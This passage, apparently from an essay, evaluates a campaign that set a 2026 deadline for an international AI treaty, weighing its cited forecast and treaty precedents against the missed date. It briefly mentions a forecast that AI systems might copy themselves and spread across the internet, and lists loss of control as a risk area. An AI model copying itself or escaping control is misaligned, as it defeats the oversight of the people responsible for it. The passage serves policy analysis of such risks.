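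The organisers chose 2026 because they thought the danger might arrive soon. They cited a forecast, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. That estimate relates to *T* and may have been reasonable. As evidence that an agreement was feasible, they cited past successes such as the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties. Those treaties show that rivals can agree, but none of them came into force within fifteen months of the start of talks.

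The deadline may still have been useful. The organisers say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries, and that participants in six workshops kept naming the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. This preparation might shorten a later negotiation. The missed date is new evidence about *L*, though not about whether the danger is real. Governments did not begin formal talks despite fifteen months of campaigning and a serious incident midway through.
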